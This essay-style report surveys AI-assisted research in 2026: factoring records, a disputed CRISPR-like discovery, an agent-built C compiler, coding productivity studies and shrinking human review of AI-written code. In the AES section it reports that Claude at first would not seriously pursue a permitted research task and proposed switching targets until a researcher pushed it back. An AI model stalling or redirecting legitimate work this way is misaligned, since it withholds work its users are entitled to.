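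The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than HAWK of one person getting ahead of a whole field, because HAWK's reviewers may not have tried very hard, while mathematicians had tried hard to prove the hypothesis since 1859. It is a claim about the zeros of a particular function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude had only raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that by the end of November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the whole hypothesis with Claude.

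### Two factoring records in sixteen days

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. This broke a record that had stood since 2020. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again by factoring a 270-digit number with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

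Neither record needed a new algorithm. Lu started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program also used for the 2020 record. Devin agents helped him move the slowest parts to GPUs, tune the settings and organise the run. The calculation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu estimates that his version made the most laborious stage about ten times cheaper than with the best previous public method.

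Weis also adapted existing software. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts Weis's run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. At Lu's price per GPU-day, this would cost over $900,000. Both men used spare capacity, so their employers paid much less, but few people outside such companies have a thousand idle GPUs. In both cases, a tiny core team had the support of a very large organisation.

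*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on the cipher, calls the records "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that the 2048-bit keys now in common use are still about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways in November to make attacks on older 1024-bit keys cheaper.

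### Who guided the search for an enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. The system has repeated sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that became a gene-editing tool. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search for oddities like this one, and that nobody at the company knows what the system does. The search took 21 hours. The company's scientists provided "only high-level direction", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

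Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubted Anthropic's account of the CRISPR-like discovery. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that his team had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

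If Anthropic's account is right, two groups found the same thing independently, as GCHQ and the American academics did with public-key cryptography. Matching a specialist team in 21 hours would still be impressive, but the agents would have caught up with the field's best people without passing them. If Mestre is right, someone did part of the hard work before the 21 hours began by deciding which data to search and what would count as strange.

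Anthropic's scientists may also have supplied specialist knowledge earlier, by training Claude in what to look for, even if they did not steer it during the research. The company formed its biology group in the spring of 2026 and made one team responsible for both training Claude in biology and running laboratory experiments.

Laboratory work also limits how much AI can speed up biology. In another Anthropic project, Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Preparing such designs used to take experts days or weeks, but testing them in a laboratory still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

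### One person and sixteen agents

Software is easier to test. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced about 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux. Four people working on Multics in the 1960s needed two years to write a compiler.

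Carlini's agents had advantages that the Multics programmers lacked. Compilers are among the best-documented programs, and the agents could check their results against those of GCC, a mature free compiler. Carlini also put much of his effort into the tests the agents used to judge their progress. Their compiler still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on some machines, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's.

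### More code than software

Accounts of individual projects like Carlini's are biased toward success, since few people write about agents that failed. Studies of whole companies are less prone to this bias. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), rose from an average of 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

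AI probably caused only part of this increase. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months, and cautiously estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when people started using AI and grew further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use more AI. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones was too small to distinguish from chance.

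By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. People still had to choose the work, direct the agents and review the results, so this figure does not mean they got ten times as much done. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though a poor design can take years to cause trouble.

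Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Customers may therefore see less of the gain than the increase in coding suggests. Each release may contain more than before, which a count of releases would miss. Even so, a small team's strength as a competitor clearly grows less than the amount of code it writes.

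### Writing code and choosing research

AI research involves a lot of programming, so it should get part of the same benefit. Suppose coding takes up a fraction $f$ of a project and AI makes it $s$ times as fast. The whole project then goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. If coding is half the work and AI does it ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast, because people would still have to choose what to try, wait for training runs and judge the results.

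AI companies often ask their own staff how much faster AI makes them, but people are poor judges of this. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' mistaken impression is still a good reason to prefer measurements to surveys.

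In Anthropic's second cryptographic result of July 2026, Claude did all the cryptography while a person chose the direction of the research. Claude found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Cryptographers often study such versions, and the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier method, though still far too slow to use. At first Claude would not seriously look for an attack, because it had concluded that such a heavily studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left.

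The researcher told Claude that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible. Over the next few days the researcher sent a few more short messages, including one rejecting Claude's suggestion to switch to another cipher. The messages set the problem and the standard of success and kept Claude working, but they contained no mathematics. Clifford Cocks thought it had helped him at GCHQ not to know how many people had already tried his problem, an advantage that a model trained on the published literature lacks.

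A developer's account of writing a factoring program, *quadratic sieve*, describes a similar problem with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Its code always compiled, and it quickly spotted the sort of small errors that used to give the developer trouble. But it tended not to experiment or analyse beyond writing code and seeing whether it worked, so the developer had to keep asking for data. One person's experience doesn't establish much, but this problem would matter more in AI research, which depends more on good experiments than factoring does.

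### The time it takes to check

Claude found its AES attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. If Claude had found the attack instantly, the work would still have taken about four weeks instead of five. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because the researcher could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

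In AI research, a program that makes training faster is easy to test, at least on a small scale, but testing whether a new method will make the next large model more capable may take a training run lasting months. No company can afford many of those runs.

Human checking is also declining in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those with them. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat its code. But for contributors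 classed as "fleet operators", apparently those who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

In a separate sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code were merged faster than those from core members, whereas core members' pull requests were merged faster when people wrote the code without AI. Neither study covers the private code of the leading AI companies, where most of the research that matters for self-improvement happens.

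Reducing review speeds up research until a serious mistake gets through. Cryptographers have responded to the large number of AI results by organising more checking, and 21 of them have formed a panel to assess claimed breaks.

### What a small AI company can and can't do

Most of the people in these cases worked for companies with very large resources. Leading AI developers employ thousands of people, and a single compute deal between Anthropic and Riot Platforms was worth $9.1 billion, according to Azumo's *Claude Just Made Progress on a Decades-Old Math Problem in Two Sessions* (2026), a vendor's newsletter. Employees can also use models that outsiders can't. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that Mythos was still unreleased when Anthropic published the HAWK attack. An equally able university researcher therefore could not have done the same work.

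Cognition is small by comparison, but well funded. Three young programmers with five gold medals between them from the International Olympiad in Informatics founded it, and in May 2026 it raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion, according to Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026). The amount raised is about a ninth of what Anthropic agreed to in the Riot deal alone.

In September Cognition released a coding model, SWE-2. It had not trained the model from scratch, but had trained Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, further. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives these scores:

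| Coding test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (Cognition's own) | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Cognition's SWE-2 came close to the leaders or beat them on the first two tests, and on Cognition's own test it cost 64% less to run than Fable 5.1. On the third test it scored about half as high as the leaders. Cognition's further training of Kimi K3 added four to six points on each test, so how close SWE-2 got depended mainly on how good Kimi K3 already was. A company that builds on someone else's model can catch up cheaply where that model is strong, but has much more trouble where it is weak.

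Investors are also paying for more direct attempts at self-improvement. Two former Google researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to have AI design the chips that AI runs on, and in January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Investors hope this will work, but to show that it does, the company would need a chip designed by its AI that makes the next round of AI noticeably better. Manufacturing a chip takes many months, however quickly AI designs it.

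The large companies have had trouble keeping their results secret. In late November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, citing several reliable sources, that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had unpublished results relevant to codebreaking. Within days this grew into a rumour that AI had broken RSA. Anthropic did have a new result, which the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called "very significant", but it was theoretical and did not threaten the encryption now in use (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). News that a result existed got out before the method did, and that may be enough to start rivals looking for the method, as with OpenAI's o1.

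### Many copies of one model

A company with enough compute can run a thousand copies of its best model. Brooks's law applies much less to these copies than to a thousand people, because a new copy already has all the model's general knowledge and can read a project's notes in minutes. When the company improves the model, it can replace every copy at once, whereas a thousand people would each need retraining.

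The drawback is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many copies each estimate how well an experiment will turn out, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging $n$ estimates is then only as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 950 copies and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. With a million copies it is still about ten. Different people also share mistakes, especially if they trained in the same field, but they have read different books and worked on different projects.

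In the HAWK project, two copies considered the idea that eventually worked. One rejected it too early, the other found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Chance differences in what copies try first can therefore partly substitute for the different backgrounds of people in a human team. On AES, though, Claude's early runs gave up for much the same reason, and more copies would probably have given up too.

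Copies of an AI have coordination problems too. When Carlini's sixteen agents began compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work, so sixteen agents achieved little more than one. He solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, which left the agents with different bugs to find. Large human organisations also divide up their work to avoid this kind of duplication.

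A thousand copies of an AI are more useful when right answers are easier to recognise. If one success is enough and checking is quick, as with factoring, it doesn't matter if 999 copies fail, provided they don't all try the same thing. In AI research, the copies could test thousands of small ideas in this way. But they would have to share the few large training runs the company can afford and agree on which ideas to put into them.
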